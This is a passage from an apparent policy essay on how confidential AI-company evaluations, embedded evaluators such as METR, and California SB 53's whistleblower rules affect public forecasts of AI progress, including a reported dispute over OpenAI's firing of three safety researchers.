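OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. If a measure of AI's ability doubles every seven months, a seven-month delay means the published figure is half the current one. METR now works inside both companies and could in principle compare them on the same measures, if both let it publish the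 result.

### Employees who speak up

Evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look. According to a California Assembly analysis, current and former OpenAI employees complained in a June 2024 open letter that AI companies had only "weak obligations" to share what they knew about AI's risks. California's SB 53 gives some employees legal protection, but Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies.

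The final text of the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. Other employees keep their rights under California's general whistleblower law. Neither law would clearly protect an engineer who told a journalist that research was moving much faster than the company had said.

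A dispute at OpenAI showed how hard the line can be to draw. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

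The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the explanation he received was about how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The public evidence isn't enough to tell which account is right. Whatever happened, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators, and evaluators who hear less will make worse forecasts. SB 53's new whistleblower protections are little help, because the list of people employees can report to doesn't include outside evaluators such as METR.

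### Can confidential disclosure improve public forecasts?

Secret evidence can improve outsiders' forecasts if someone who sees it publishes a conclusion and readers have some reason to trust that conclusion. As an invented example, suppose a reader thinks there is a 40 percent chance that a company's research has doubled in speed, and an evaluator with inside access then announces that it has. If the evaluator would say this 80 percent of the time when it was true and 20 percent of the time when it was false, the reader should raise the estimate to about 73 percent. If the evaluator would wrongly say it 40 percent of the time, with the 80 percent rate unchanged, the estimate should rise only to about 57 percent. The announcement should therefore change readers' estimates much more when the evaluator has a good record, and none of the embedded evaluators has had time to build one.

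A confidential filing that leads to no public statement doesn't directly improve public forecasts. It may still improve a government's decisions if somebody capable reads it. Briggs had the British reports in 1941 and locked them in his safe. California's emergency office could likewise leave its quarterly summaries unused, especially if the few people allowed to read them can't judge a company's reasoning.

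Companies could also publish their forecasts after a delay. A company might give an evaluator a dated prediction, such as the score it expects its best internal model to reach by next June, and let the evaluator publish it a year or so after that date. By then competitors would gain little from it, and the public could see whether the company's forecasts tended to be too early or too late. When companies redact documents they publish under SB 53's transparency rules, the law already requires them to keep the unredacted versions for five years, but it never requires companies to release them.
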